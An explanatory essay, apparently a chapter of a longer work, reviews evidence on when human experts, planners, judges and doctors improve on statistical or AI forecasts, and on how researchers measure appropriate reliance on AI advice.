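One reply in defence of expert judgement is that in many of these studies the expert and the formula had the same information. Such studies test which of them combines a given set of facts better, whereas premise 2 is about facts that the formula lacks. This is a good reply, but it only partly defends the experts, because some of the 136 studies gave them extra information, and Grove and co-authors found that experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. Interviews may be a poor source of facts, though, and the café owner who sees a gap in the flood wall has better evidence than a psychologist with an impression of a stranger.

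Critics also object to the choice of tasks. Comparing an expert with a formula requires many similar cases with recorded outcomes, and facts as rare as a broken leg will hardly ever appear among them. That is true, but companies buy forecasting tools for much the same kind of task, so the bias matters less to them than it might seem to. The critics' complaint that the studies used mediocre experts is weaker, because Grove and co-authors found that the formulas did better regardless of the judges' experience.

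The count of wins and losses also leaves out the most useful comparison, which is between the model alone and the model combined with the expert's judgement. The coat buyer could improve on more accurate software because her mistakes were different, so the expert in any of the 64 ties, or even in a loss, might still have been well worth consulting. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe pathologists who examined tissue from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and rated its overall severity. Their ratings bore no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the tissue features they had recorded did predict survival. The formula depended on the pathologists' observations, even though the pathologists combined those observations badly in their own ratings.

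The literature gives strong reasons not to replace a good formula with an expert, but it shows much less clearly that the expert has nothing to add. To settle whether experts can improve a forecast, researchers need cases in which people saw one, changed it and later learned what happened.

### Planners who adjust sales forecasts

Demand planning provides many such cases. A company's software forecasts sales of each product, planners raise or lower some of the figures, and a few weeks later the company can compare both sets of forecasts with actual sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies based in Britain, which made medicines, food and cleaning products or ran shops. The planners met to discuss promotions, customers' plans, the weather and recent errors, so they had information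 that the software lacked.

An earlier version of the study, by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, gives detailed figures. In the three manufacturing companies, planners changed between 61% and 92% of the forecasts. The errors below are percentages of actual sales:

| Manufacturers' adjustment | Cases | Average error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Wrong direction |
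|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1%, then 39.6% | 20.2%, then 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9%, then 26.6% | 20.7%, then 15.7% | 28.3% |

Downward adjustments reduced both the median and the average error. Upward adjustments reduced the median error slightly but raised the average, because a minority of them made the forecasts much worse. Planners expecting a successful promotion seem to have been too optimistic, and Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, suggest that some of this optimism came from colleagues in sales and marketing.

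The researchers' error measure probably exaggerates the harm from upward adjustments. If software forecasts 100 units and the company sells 300, the error is 67% of sales. If a planner forecasts 300 and the company sells 100, the error is 200%, although both forecasts miss by 200 units. The error can't exceed 100% when a forecast is too low, but it has no limit when a forecast is too high, so optimistic planners get larger percentage errors for the same miss in units. The share of adjustments in the wrong direction doesn't have this problem, and by that measure the gap between upward and downward adjustments is much smaller.

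Larger adjustments were also more likely to be in the right direction. Among the manufacturers' upward adjustments, 55% of the smaller half were in the right direction, little better than chance, compared with 74% of the larger half. For downward adjustments, the figures were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin explain that planners need some nerve to change a forecast a lot, so they do it only with good reason, whereas many small changes were just tweaks to show that somebody had looked. This fits the broken-leg case, in which a strong and checkable fact justifies a large departure from the model. But planners' larger adjustments also tended to overshoot, so even when they correctly predicted that sales would rise, they often overestimated the increase.

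Overall, the manufacturers' planners reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin add that the reduction would have been over 20 points if the companies had banned upward adjustments and kept downward ones. These figures don't seem to have the same base, because in the table 3.6 points is an average over all 7,405 adjustments, while 20 points is an average over only the downward ones. Over all 7,405, a ban on upward adjustments would have reduced the error by about 9 points, still more than twice what the planners achieved.

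Upward adjustments doubled the retailer's average error from 32% to 65%, but its planners often gave as their forecast the stock needed to cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than the sales they expected. They were mixing a judgement about the cost of empty shelves into a prediction, much as people do when they make a recommendation. In the study, their numbers were still scored for accuracy as sales forecasts.

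The manufacturers' gains also can't be credited entirely to outside information, because some of them must have come from planners correcting a poor model. The software extrapolated each product's past sales, and not always well. For the products whose forecasts the planners lowered, its average error was 46.9%, while repeating the last month's sales would have given an error of 41.4%. A better model could have achieved that part of the gains without the planners.

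The data are from 2003 to 2005. A current system may use promotions, prices and weather, which were a large part of what those planners knew, so a planner in 2026 is unlikely to improve on its forecasts as much. Planners' optimism is less likely to have gone away, because their colleagues still want promotions to succeed.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, where staff often leave quickly. The firms introduced a job test that rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Employees hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired before.

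The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who made more exceptions hired employees who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions because they noticed something in an interview that the test missed, those who made more of them should have hired people who were at least as good.

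Some green applicants whom managers had passed over were hired later, and they tended to stay longer than the yellow applicants who had been preferred to them. This suggests that the managers who often departed from the test were not doing so because their green applicants were unusually weak. The researchers also found no sign that exceptions raised output in the firms that had data on it, as they might have if managers had been giving up length of service for better work.

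This is good evidence that managers' exceptions did harm on average, but it covers one kind of job, in which staying is a large part of what the employer wants. A firm choosing a head of research has fewer comparable past hires to build a test from and more to learn by talking to the candidates.

### The outcomes that nobody sees

The hiring study needed a special check because an employer never finds out how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. This *missing-outcome problem* arises whenever a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. Sales planners hardly face it, because they see the month's sales whatever they forecast. The problem is severe in bail decisions, because a court sees outcomes only for the defendants it releases before trial.

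Suppose a tool gives each of 100 defendants a 30% chance of missing their court date. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12, or 20%, fail to appear. The court's records would be the same whether she picked out the reliable defendants or the tool overstated everyone's risk. If the tool was right about the whole group, 18 of the 40 she jailed would have failed to appear, a rate of 45%, and she has real skill. If the true rate was 20% throughout, she chose no better than chance and jailed 32 people who would have turned up.

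*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compares New York City judges with an algorithm on arrests from 2008 to 2013. Researchers can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, but the paper partly gets around this problem. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less by rota, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 60. The researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes they know, and remove the 30 that the algorithm rates riskiest, as if they had been jailed. That leaves 60 released, the same number as under the strict judge. If 12 of the algorithm's 60 missed court and 16 of the strict judge's 60 did, the algorithm chose better.

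The algorithm chose better by a wide margin. Judges released nearly half of the defendants it placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56% of those released missed court. In a simulation of the whole system, the algorithm could have cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more missed appearances. These two reductions are less certain than the comparison between judges because they rely on estimates of how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

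The judges had information that the algorithm lacked, such as how a defendant behaved in the courtroom and whether his family had come. To test whether this information helped, the researchers built a second model that predicted what judges usually decided given the facts of a case. Releasing people according to that model gave better results than the judges' own decisions. So when judges departed from their usual practice, whether because of the defendant's manner or their own mood, their decisions were worse on balance. A judge might answer that she had other aims than getting people back to court, such as keeping a parent with a child, and the simulation didn't measure those.

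These judges never saw the algorithm, so they were not overriding it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who did see an algorithm's recommendations. They also used the near-random assignment of cases, comparing misconduct under each judge's decisions with what it would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. 90% of the judges did no better than the algorithm, and most of these made overrides that were no better than random ones.

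The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant private information and to react less to striking recent events. Premise 2 therefore holds in this court, but only for a small minority of the people who would be told to use their own judgement. The court would lose more than it gained by letting every judge override the algorithm, but banning overrides would lose what its best judges know. The two groups are hard to tell apart, because an unskilled judge with a short record can look excellent by luck.

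### Call screeners and a faulty score

People have done better at noticing when a tool has broken down. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about possible child abuse use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which ones to investigate. For a time after the tool was introduced, a technical fault made it miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low without being told. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculates the correct scores and describes what the staff did.

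The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when it was so high that they needed a supervisor's permission to turn the call away. They could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, so they had a fair chance of noticing a score that made no sense.

The study shows that the screeners often caught a faulty calculation, which is valuable because no test done before a tool goes on sale can rule out a later fault. But it measured the screeners against the corrected score, not against what happened to the children, so it can't show that they would improve on the tool when it was working.

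### A test for whether experts add anything

Comparing an expert's accuracy with a model's can't show whether the expert has information the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) proposes a more direct test that looks only at cases the model cannot tell apart.

Suppose a hospital uses a score to predict which patients with internal bleeding will come to harm. Two patients with identical values for everything in the score must get the same forecast. If a doctor admits one and sends the other home, she has either seen a difference that the score leaves out or chosen arbitrarily. If her choices are arbitrary, swapping the two decisions should not make them worse on average.

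The test collects many such pairs and measures how well the doctors' decisions match the outcomes. It then repeatedly shuffles the decisions within each pair at random and measures the match again. If the real decisions match the outcomes better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the doctors were using information outside the score. Only pairs in which both the decisions and the outcomes differ affect the result. With ten such pairs, a doctor who chose at random would admit the right patient in nine or more only about 1% of the time.

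Alur and co-authors ran the test on emergency doctors and a common risk score for acute bleeding in the stomach and gut. The doctors' decisions contained information that the score lacked. The researchers see this as a reason for doctors and algorithms to work together, even where the algorithm is far more accurate.

This helps to explain how the older findings fit together. A doctor may notice that a patient looks grey, which the score leaves out, but also give too much weight to the patient's age, which the score handles well. She would then lose to the formula in the kind of contest Meehl counted but still pass this test, so premise 2 would be true of her and premise 3 would be false.

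Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for improving on the model, as *Auditing for Human Expertise* acknowledges. Someone still has to find a way to use the doctor's knowledge without including her mistakes. The result also depends on which model she is compared with. If she noticed a line in the patient's notes, a newer model that reads the notes could eliminate her advantage. Treatment also changes outcomes, as in the pneumonia example, so the doctors' choices are harder to evaluate.

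### AI forecasters against skilled people in 2026

The formulas and algorithms in these studies worked from fixed lists of variables. An AI forecaster built on a language model can search the news, so it can also use facts that nobody chose as variables in advance. On questions about elections, wars and interest rates, a well-read person therefore has much less to add than before.

The main comparison with the best human forecasters comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Half of its questions come from data series, such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from forecasting sites and betting markets. In October 2025, superforecasters were still clearly ahead of the best language model. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from the start-up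 Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

Harford reports that by October 2026 the superforecasters' score was 68.9 and the best AI system's was 68.8. Members of the public scored 62.8, and language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61. On this scale, someone who answers 50% to everything scores 50, and someone who is always certain and always right scores 100. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that then happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't.

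The two groups answered different questions, the superforecasters in 2024 and the AI systems since then. ForecastBench adjusts for how hard each question is, but the Forecasting Research Institute warns that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. "Indistinguishable" means only that the data can't rule out equal accuracy. Superforecasters were still ahead of the xAI and Google DeepMind systems by a margin that chance would produce about one time in seven.

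Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputes the claim that AI forecasts are as accurate as those of superforecasters. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main complaint is reasonable. The superforecasters in the 2024 round worked largely alone and hardly revised their answers, whereas Good Judgment has them discuss questions in teams and update as news arrives. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained that the benchmark is unfair to the AI, because it compares one system with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, and a crowd's median is usually more accurate than a typical member. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

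A more awkward problem is that ForecastBench shows entrants the current price for its market questions. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, so it was in effect copying them. Dominus (2026), writing under a pseudonym, checked the results as of 11 August 2026 in *The Copier Line*. Of the entrants with enough finished market questions to test, 442 had scored worse than the price. After allowing for the number of entrants, none had reliably beaten it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A trader who could see the price would therefore have had little reason to adjust it towards most of these forecasts.

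Contests on Metaculus avoid the problem of different years. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in all four quarterly matches from July 2024 to June 2025, although in one quarter the gap was small enough to be due to chance. This is the best direct evidence that humans forecast better, but it is more than a year old. The professionals still led the site's continuous ranking in May 2026, but that ranking covers ordinary AI models, not the specialised systems that companies now sell.

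Those systems compete against people in the Metaculus Cup. In spring 2026, humans took first and second place and Preseen's system took third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that forecasters on the site then gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer cup. A bot did win in September, and AI systems also took second and fifth place. The Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang, a developer in Texas, built the winning bot and told the press he had spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

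One cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part, and the humans who enter aren't necessarily the world's best. The scoring also rewards diligence, because points go to whoever stays closest to the truth for longest. In the spring cup, a simple bot running an ordinary Claude model came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but it was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Many of the people it beat had not taken part much. A manager may care about diligence as well as insight, but diligence isn't the same as better judgement on a question that both the person and the bot have studied.

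All the cup's questions finish within about four months. Yann Riviere of Mantic believes people still forecast better than AI on questions that run for years, but accepts that good AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. By August 2026, less than a year later, he thought they were close. He had come to believe that forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long, and that AI can now do that analysis. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If he is right, some of what looked like human insight was a shortcut, useful only while the full analysis took too long. He still finds that AI systems sometimes make overconfident forecasts,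 misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

### People and AI forecasting together

Contests between human and AI forecasters don't show whether a person who can see an AI forecast should change it. Research on people and AI forecasting together has mostly tested instead whether the AI improves the person's forecasts.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind. The researchers gave 991 people six forecasting questions and a language model to consult. Some people had an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo that was told to forecast carefully, and others had one that was told to be overconfident and ignore how often similar events had happened. A control group had a weaker model that gave no probabilities. People with either GPT-4 Turbo assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group.

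Surprisingly, even the deliberately flawed assistant helped, but six questions are too few to say much about why. The comparison also shows how much the assistants improved people's forecasts, but not whether people improved the assistants' forecasts, or by how much. GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023 and forecast much less well than the systems of 2026. A person who improved its forecasts by adding common sense might make a current system's forecasts worse.

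*AIA Forecaster*, a 2025 report from the investment firm Bridgewater on its own AI system, offers a better way to approach the question. On questions from busy betting markets, the system was less accurate than the market price, which combines the views of many people. But a mixture of the two was more accurate than the price alone, so the weaker forecaster still had something to add. The same could be true of a person working with a stronger AI. To test this, one could record both forecasts before either influences the other, then check whether a mixture is more accurate than the AI alone. Makers of forecasting bots already run similar tests on combinations of AI models. Mantic, for example, tested a group of four models and kept a less famous one because its mistakes differed from the others'.

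Comparisons that use skilled forecasters are also becoming harder to interpret, because those forecasters now use AI for their research. The professionals on Metaculus can consult the same models they compete against. Human performance in 2026 therefore already includes some help from AI, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the forecasters' own judgement contributes.

### Public questions and private facts

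Every question in these tournaments is about a public event that anyone with an internet connection can research, so the tournaments don't test the situation described in premise 2. They can show that a bot reads public evidence as well as a superforecaster does, but not how either compares with somebody who has just had a phone call from the minister's office.

Suppose a food company asks an AI service how likely it is that the government will ban a certain colouring this year, and gets 15%. If the marketing director thinks this is too low because of the general political mood, on present evidence she should probably leave the figure alone, because the AI draws on some of the same news as she does and on more of it. But suppose an official has written to the company to ask how quickly its factory could switch to another ingredient. The service did not have that letter, and nothing in the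 results from ForecastBench or the Metaculus Cup suggests that she should ignore it.

The override studies are the better guide to the director's case, because the planners, hiring managers and judges all had private information. They suggest that she is right to believe she knows something but will probably misjudge how much it matters. The planners wanted their promotions to work and overestimated sales. If the director has spent two years arguing for a natural colouring, she may likewise read more into the letter than it contains.

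She could also ask the forecasting system again with the letter included, as Lange suggests. The work would then be divided as in the Hodgkin's disease example, with the person finding the fact and the machine combining it with everything else. This isn't always possible, because the letter may be confidential, and some private knowledge, such as a sense that the official was embarrassed on the phone, is hard to describe in a prompt without also giving the conclusion. No large study yet shows how well current systems weigh private facts that users supply.

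A company could test whether its staff's adjustments to the forecast help, but few are able to. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for their adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

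## How appropriate reliance is measured and what experiments find

Even a company that recorded its staff's adjustments would have to decide how to score them. A user may reject a forecast for a poor reason and be lucky, so a good result doesn't show that she can give her own knowledge roughly the right weight, as the accuracy argument's third premise requires. Researchers have therefore tested the premise mainly in experiments, where they know the right answers and can record what people thought before seeing any advice.

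### How far people move towards advice

For numerical estimates, researchers use weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice divided by the gap between the advice and their first estimate. The coat buyer who moved 24 of the 30 coats towards the software's forecast had a weight of advice of 0.8. The measure is unreliable when the advice is very close to the first estimate. If a hotel manager expects 120 guests on a bank holiday, sees a forecast of 121 and rounds up to 125, her weight of advice is a meaningless 5.

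The method of averaging also affects which source of advice appears to get the most weight. In an experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people on a university course played city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. They made a first forecast, saw some advice and made a final forecast. The researchers wrote the advice beforehand and attributed it to the city's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. A single weight fitted to everyone's revisions was 0.65 for the city's system and 0.55 for each of the others. Averaging each participant's weight of advice instead gave 0.38 for the city's system, 0.41 for the assistant and 0.44 for the expert.

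The fitted weights are higher because they depend more on the rounds in which the advice was far from the first forecast. Suppose the hotel manager ignores a forecast that is 10 guests above her own, and on another day raises her forecast by 80 guests when the advice is 100 above it. Her average weight is 0.4, but her fitted weight is 0.79.

The ranges of uncertainty for the three advisers overlapped widely, and participants saw each adviser on different tasks in a fixed order, so the experiment gives little reason to think people trusted one adviser more than another. By either method, participants kept much of their own first forecast, but their average error still fell by about a third after they saw the advice.

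In later rounds, participants could see the personal assistant's advice only by typing a code within ten seconds. They obtained it in about half of the rounds with a four-character code and about 30% of those with a ten-character code. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it when a code was required. Weight of advice doesn't measure this kind of neglect, because it can be calculated only when the person has seen the advice.

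More fundamentally, the weight people give to advice measures how much they rely on it, not how well. A weight of 0.4 is too low for a tool that should get 0.8 and too high for one that adds nothing. Premise 3 also requires people to move further when the advice is better, and an average weight can't show whether they do.

### A grid of right and wrong answers

Many experiments use questions with a definite answer, so that researchers can count how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad. Suppose a reviewer judges whether each of 100 insurance claims is fraudulent, a tool judges the same claims, and investigators later establish the truth:

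| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right at first | 60 | 10 |
| Reviewer wrong at first | 20 | 10 |

The reviewer alone is right 70 times and the tool alone 80 times. She then sees the tool's answers and may change hers. If she keeps her answer whenever the two agree, only the 30 disagreements can change her score. She switches to the tool's answer in 12 of the 20 disagreements where it is right, and keeps her own in 6 of the 10 where she is right. Adding the 60 cases where both were right from the start, she finishes with 60 + 12 + 6 = 78 right answers. This is 8 more than she got alone, but she would have scored 80 by accepting all the tool's answers and 90 by choosing the right answer in every disagreement.

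*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) measures this behaviour with two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often a person who was wrong at first switches to correct advice, here 12 times in 20, or 60%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often a person who was right at first keeps their answer despite wrong advice, here 6 times in 10, also 60%. A reviewer with 60% relative AI reliance would need relative self-reliance above 80% to be more accurate than this tool.

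Neither rate means much on its own. Somebody who always follows the tool has an AI reliance of 100% and a self-reliance of 0%, while somebody who tosses a coin at each disagreement has about 50% for both. Whenever the two rates add up to 100%, the person switches to bad advice as readily as to good. The reviewer's rates add up to 120%, so she can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to beat the tool.

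Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI tool's answer and could then change their own. Those who saw only the tool's answer switched to it in 29.6% of the cases where it was right and they were wrong (AI reliance), and kept their own in 71.9% of the cases where they were right and it was wrong (self-reliance). The researchers read the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But these participants switched almost as often when the tool was wrong (28.1%) as when it was right, which looks more like a general reluctance to switch.

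The reluctance was also sensible. The tool was 86% accurate on hotel reviews in general, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time, to get enough bad advice to study. Participants were right 55.5% of the time before the advice and 53.9% after it, so they would have lost nothing by ignoring the tool. Yet the measure counts every rejection of correct advice as under-reliance.

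A change in one rate can mislead in the same way. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw examples with the AI's advice accepted correct advice more often than people who saw only which features had influenced the AI, but the examples also made them less likely to resist wrong advice. If a supplier published only the first result, it would seem to have helped users judge the advice, when they might just have been agreeing with the tool more often.

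Researchers don't agree on what counts as over-reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three definitions. Ten experiments used an older definition, which counts every wrong answer that matches the tool's as over-reliance, even if the person had chosen that answer before seeing the tool's. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' rates, which leave out cases where the person and the tool agreed from the start.

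The claims reviewer's main fault depends on which definition is used. Under the older one, she over-relied 14 times, in the 4 cases where she gave up a right answer for the tool's wrong one and the 10 where both were wrong. She under-relied 8 times, so her main fault was over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues' definition leaves out the 10 shared mistakes, so she over-relied only 4 times and her main fault was under-reliance. Their definition seems better for judging the tool's influence, because the tool didn't cause those 10 mistakes. But it misses one possible harm, since a reviewer may stop looking when the tool confirms her wrong answer.

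### Following too often, too seldom or at the wrong times

Two people can follow a tool equally often and get very different results. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI that is right in 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions and a person who accepts 7 of its recommendations. Her accuracy can range from 40% to 100%, depending on which 7 she accepts.

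*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact to divide a user's losses into two parts. The claims reviewer followed the tool in 16 of the 30 disagreements, and ideally she would have followed it in 20. Suppose she had still followed it only 16 times, but always when it was right. She would also have kept her own answer in all 10 cases where she was right, for a total of 60 + 16 + 10 = 86 right answers.

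She therefore lost 4 answers (90 − 86) by following the tool too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. She lost another 8 (86 − 78) by following it in the wrong cases, which they call *discrimination loss*. A manager who persuaded her to trust the tool more, without helping her tell good advice from bad, could recover at most 4 of the 12 lost answers.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from an American law-school entrance test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Together they did better than either did alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible improvement. The original researchers had blamed over-reliance, because people followed the AI somewhat too often. But this explained very little of the shortfall, nearly all of which came from following the AI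 on the wrong questions.

Another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, used an AI so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained almost nothing by using their own judgement. Such an experiment can't test whether people add anything useful. The third experiment asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants made better use of the AI's advice when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no, which is mildly encouraging for suppliers that sell probabilities.

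These results depend on how well an ideal user could have done. The main figures compare participants with someone who had perfect hindsight about the cases in the experiment, a standard nobody could meet. Guo and colleagues also used a more cautious benchmark, based on whether the person or the AI did better in each group of similar cases, and report that their conclusions held.

### What the user could have known

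The reviewer may not have been able to score 90 on the insurance claims. If nothing on her screen or in the files distinguished the claims that the tool got wrong from those it got right, her best policy would have been to accept all its answers. She would then have followed bad advice in all 10 cases where only she was right, and a researcher who looked at the outcomes would have recorded 10 instances of over-reliance.

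*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes separate names for these two ways of judging reliance. *Outcome-graded reliance* is appropriate if the advice a person followed turned out to be right. *Strategy-graded reliance* is appropriate if following the advice was the better choice given what the person could know at the time. The reviewer who accepts everything has perfect strategy-graded reliance despite poor outcome-graded reliance.

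Judging a person's strategy is the fairer test, and for forecasts it is the only test that makes sense in individual cases. A sharper reader might be able to tell whether a hotel review is fake, because the answer already exists when they read it. But a flood forecast is about something that hasn't happened yet, so a single flood can't show that the café owner relied on it too much. Strategy is harder to measure because researchers have to work out what information was available and how useful it was, and most haven't tried.

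Fok and Weld also suggest that people so often fail to separate good advice from bad because they usually can't check it. They list 29 tasks in which researchers gave people an AI's answer with an explanation. In five, the explanation let people check the answer quickly, and in all five, people working with the AI beat both the AI alone and people alone. One of these tasks was to say whether a maze had a way out. Solving a maze is slow, but tracing a path that the AI has marked is easy. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, people working with the AI failed to beat whichever did better alone, the AI or people. In the remaining three they succeeded, but they also succeeded without the explanations.

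The list isn't a controlled comparison, since mazes differ from bail decisions in more than one way. But the explanation is plausible, and it is discouraging for forecasting, because nobody can check a 15% chance of a government ban the way they can check a route through a maze. A user can check some of the facts behind the forecast, such as whether a minister made the speech it relies on, and that may be the most useful check she can make.

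### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists have reported both that people avoid algorithms and that people prefer them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) presents evidence of avoidance. In several of its experiments, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done. Some participants first watched a statistical model make such predictions and saw its errors. All of them then chose whether to base their bonus on the model's predictions or their own. Those who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. This tendency to avoid an algorithm, especially after seeing it err, is called *algorithm aversion*.

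Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They gave participants identical numerical advice and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, for example, their average weight of advice was 0.45 if they were told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they were told it came from people.

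These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Dietvorst and co-authors' participants had seen the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Logg and co-authors' participants mostly hadn't. The studies also compared the algorithm with different alternatives. It is easier to prefer a model to a stranger's opinion than to one's own, and Logg and co-authors found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professional national-security forecasters, who gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did and were less accurate as a result.

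Someone can show algorithm appreciation and still under-rely on the algorithm. If they give its advice a weight of 0.45 and human advice a weight of 0.30, they favour the algorithm, but 0.45 would still be too low if the algorithm were twice as accurate as they are and its errors were unrelated to theirs.

Customers who use a forecasting tool for long enough will see it err, so they are more like Dietvorst and co-authors' participants. Probabilities make the problem worse, because each flood that follows a 20% forecast can look like a mistake even when the service is well calibrated. But seeing errors doesn't always put people off. The students who played city managers learned the true figure after each early round and kept using the advice.

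### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by about 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The claims reviewer, whose 78 fell between 70 and 80, is therefore a fairly typical case.

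The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to decide between options, and there were signs of gains in tasks where they created something, such as a piece of text. Combining people and AI tended to improve results when people alone outperformed the AI, and to worsen them when the AI alone outperformed people.

People's reluctance to switch would produce that second pattern. Suppose a reviewer follows right advice 40% of the time and rejects wrong advice 90% of the time. On the grid above, where the tool is better, she scores 60 + 8 + 9 = 77, which is 3 below the tool. If the two groups of disagreements were swapped, so that she alone was right in 20 cases and the tool alone in 10, she would score 80 without the tool and 60 + 4 + 18 = 82 with it. The same habits lose her fewer correct answers when she is right in most of the disagreements.

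This is a serious problem for premise 3, because a company normally buys a forecasting tool hoping it will be more accurate than its staff, and combining the two did worst when the tool was more accurate. The premise can be partly defended because Vaccaro and co-authors compared each combination with the better performer, which they could identify afterwards. A company with no track record for either may not know which is better. If it had to guess between the reviewer and the tool, it would average 75 right answers, fewer than the combination's 78.

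The experiments are also old by the standards of AI, but better models don't necessarily make people better at spotting the models' errors. The more a model outperforms its users, the harder it is for them to improve on its forecasts.

### Doctors with a second opinion

Experiments with doctors test people on tasks close to their own job. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI system's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments. The AI's probabilities made no difference on average, because they tended to help when its predictions were confident and to do harm when they were uncertain.

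The researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal user of Bayes' rule and identified two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. They also treated its opinion as independent of theirs, although both were based on the same X-ray, so they counted some evidence twice. The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists could learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital would usually do better to give a case to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone than to a radiologist with AI advice.

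The radiologists had useful information from the clinical history that the AI lacked, so premise 2 of the accuracy argument held. Premise 3 did not, because they failed to weigh the AI's prediction correctly against their own judgement.

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combines six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals, who read knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart traces and endoscopy images. The participants recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final diagnosis. In most settings the AI was simulated and right about 80% of the time. Accuracy rose by an average of about 2 percentage points according to the paper's summary, and by 3.5 according to its pooled analysis.

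When the AI disagreed with them, the participants switched to its answer only 28% of the time. Those who were wrong at first were roughly twice as likely to stay wrong as to accept the AI's right answer. Those who were right at first were at least four times as likely to keep their answer as to switch to the AI's wrong one. So, unlike the people judging hotel reviews, they distinguished good advice from bad, but they rejected far too much of the good advice.

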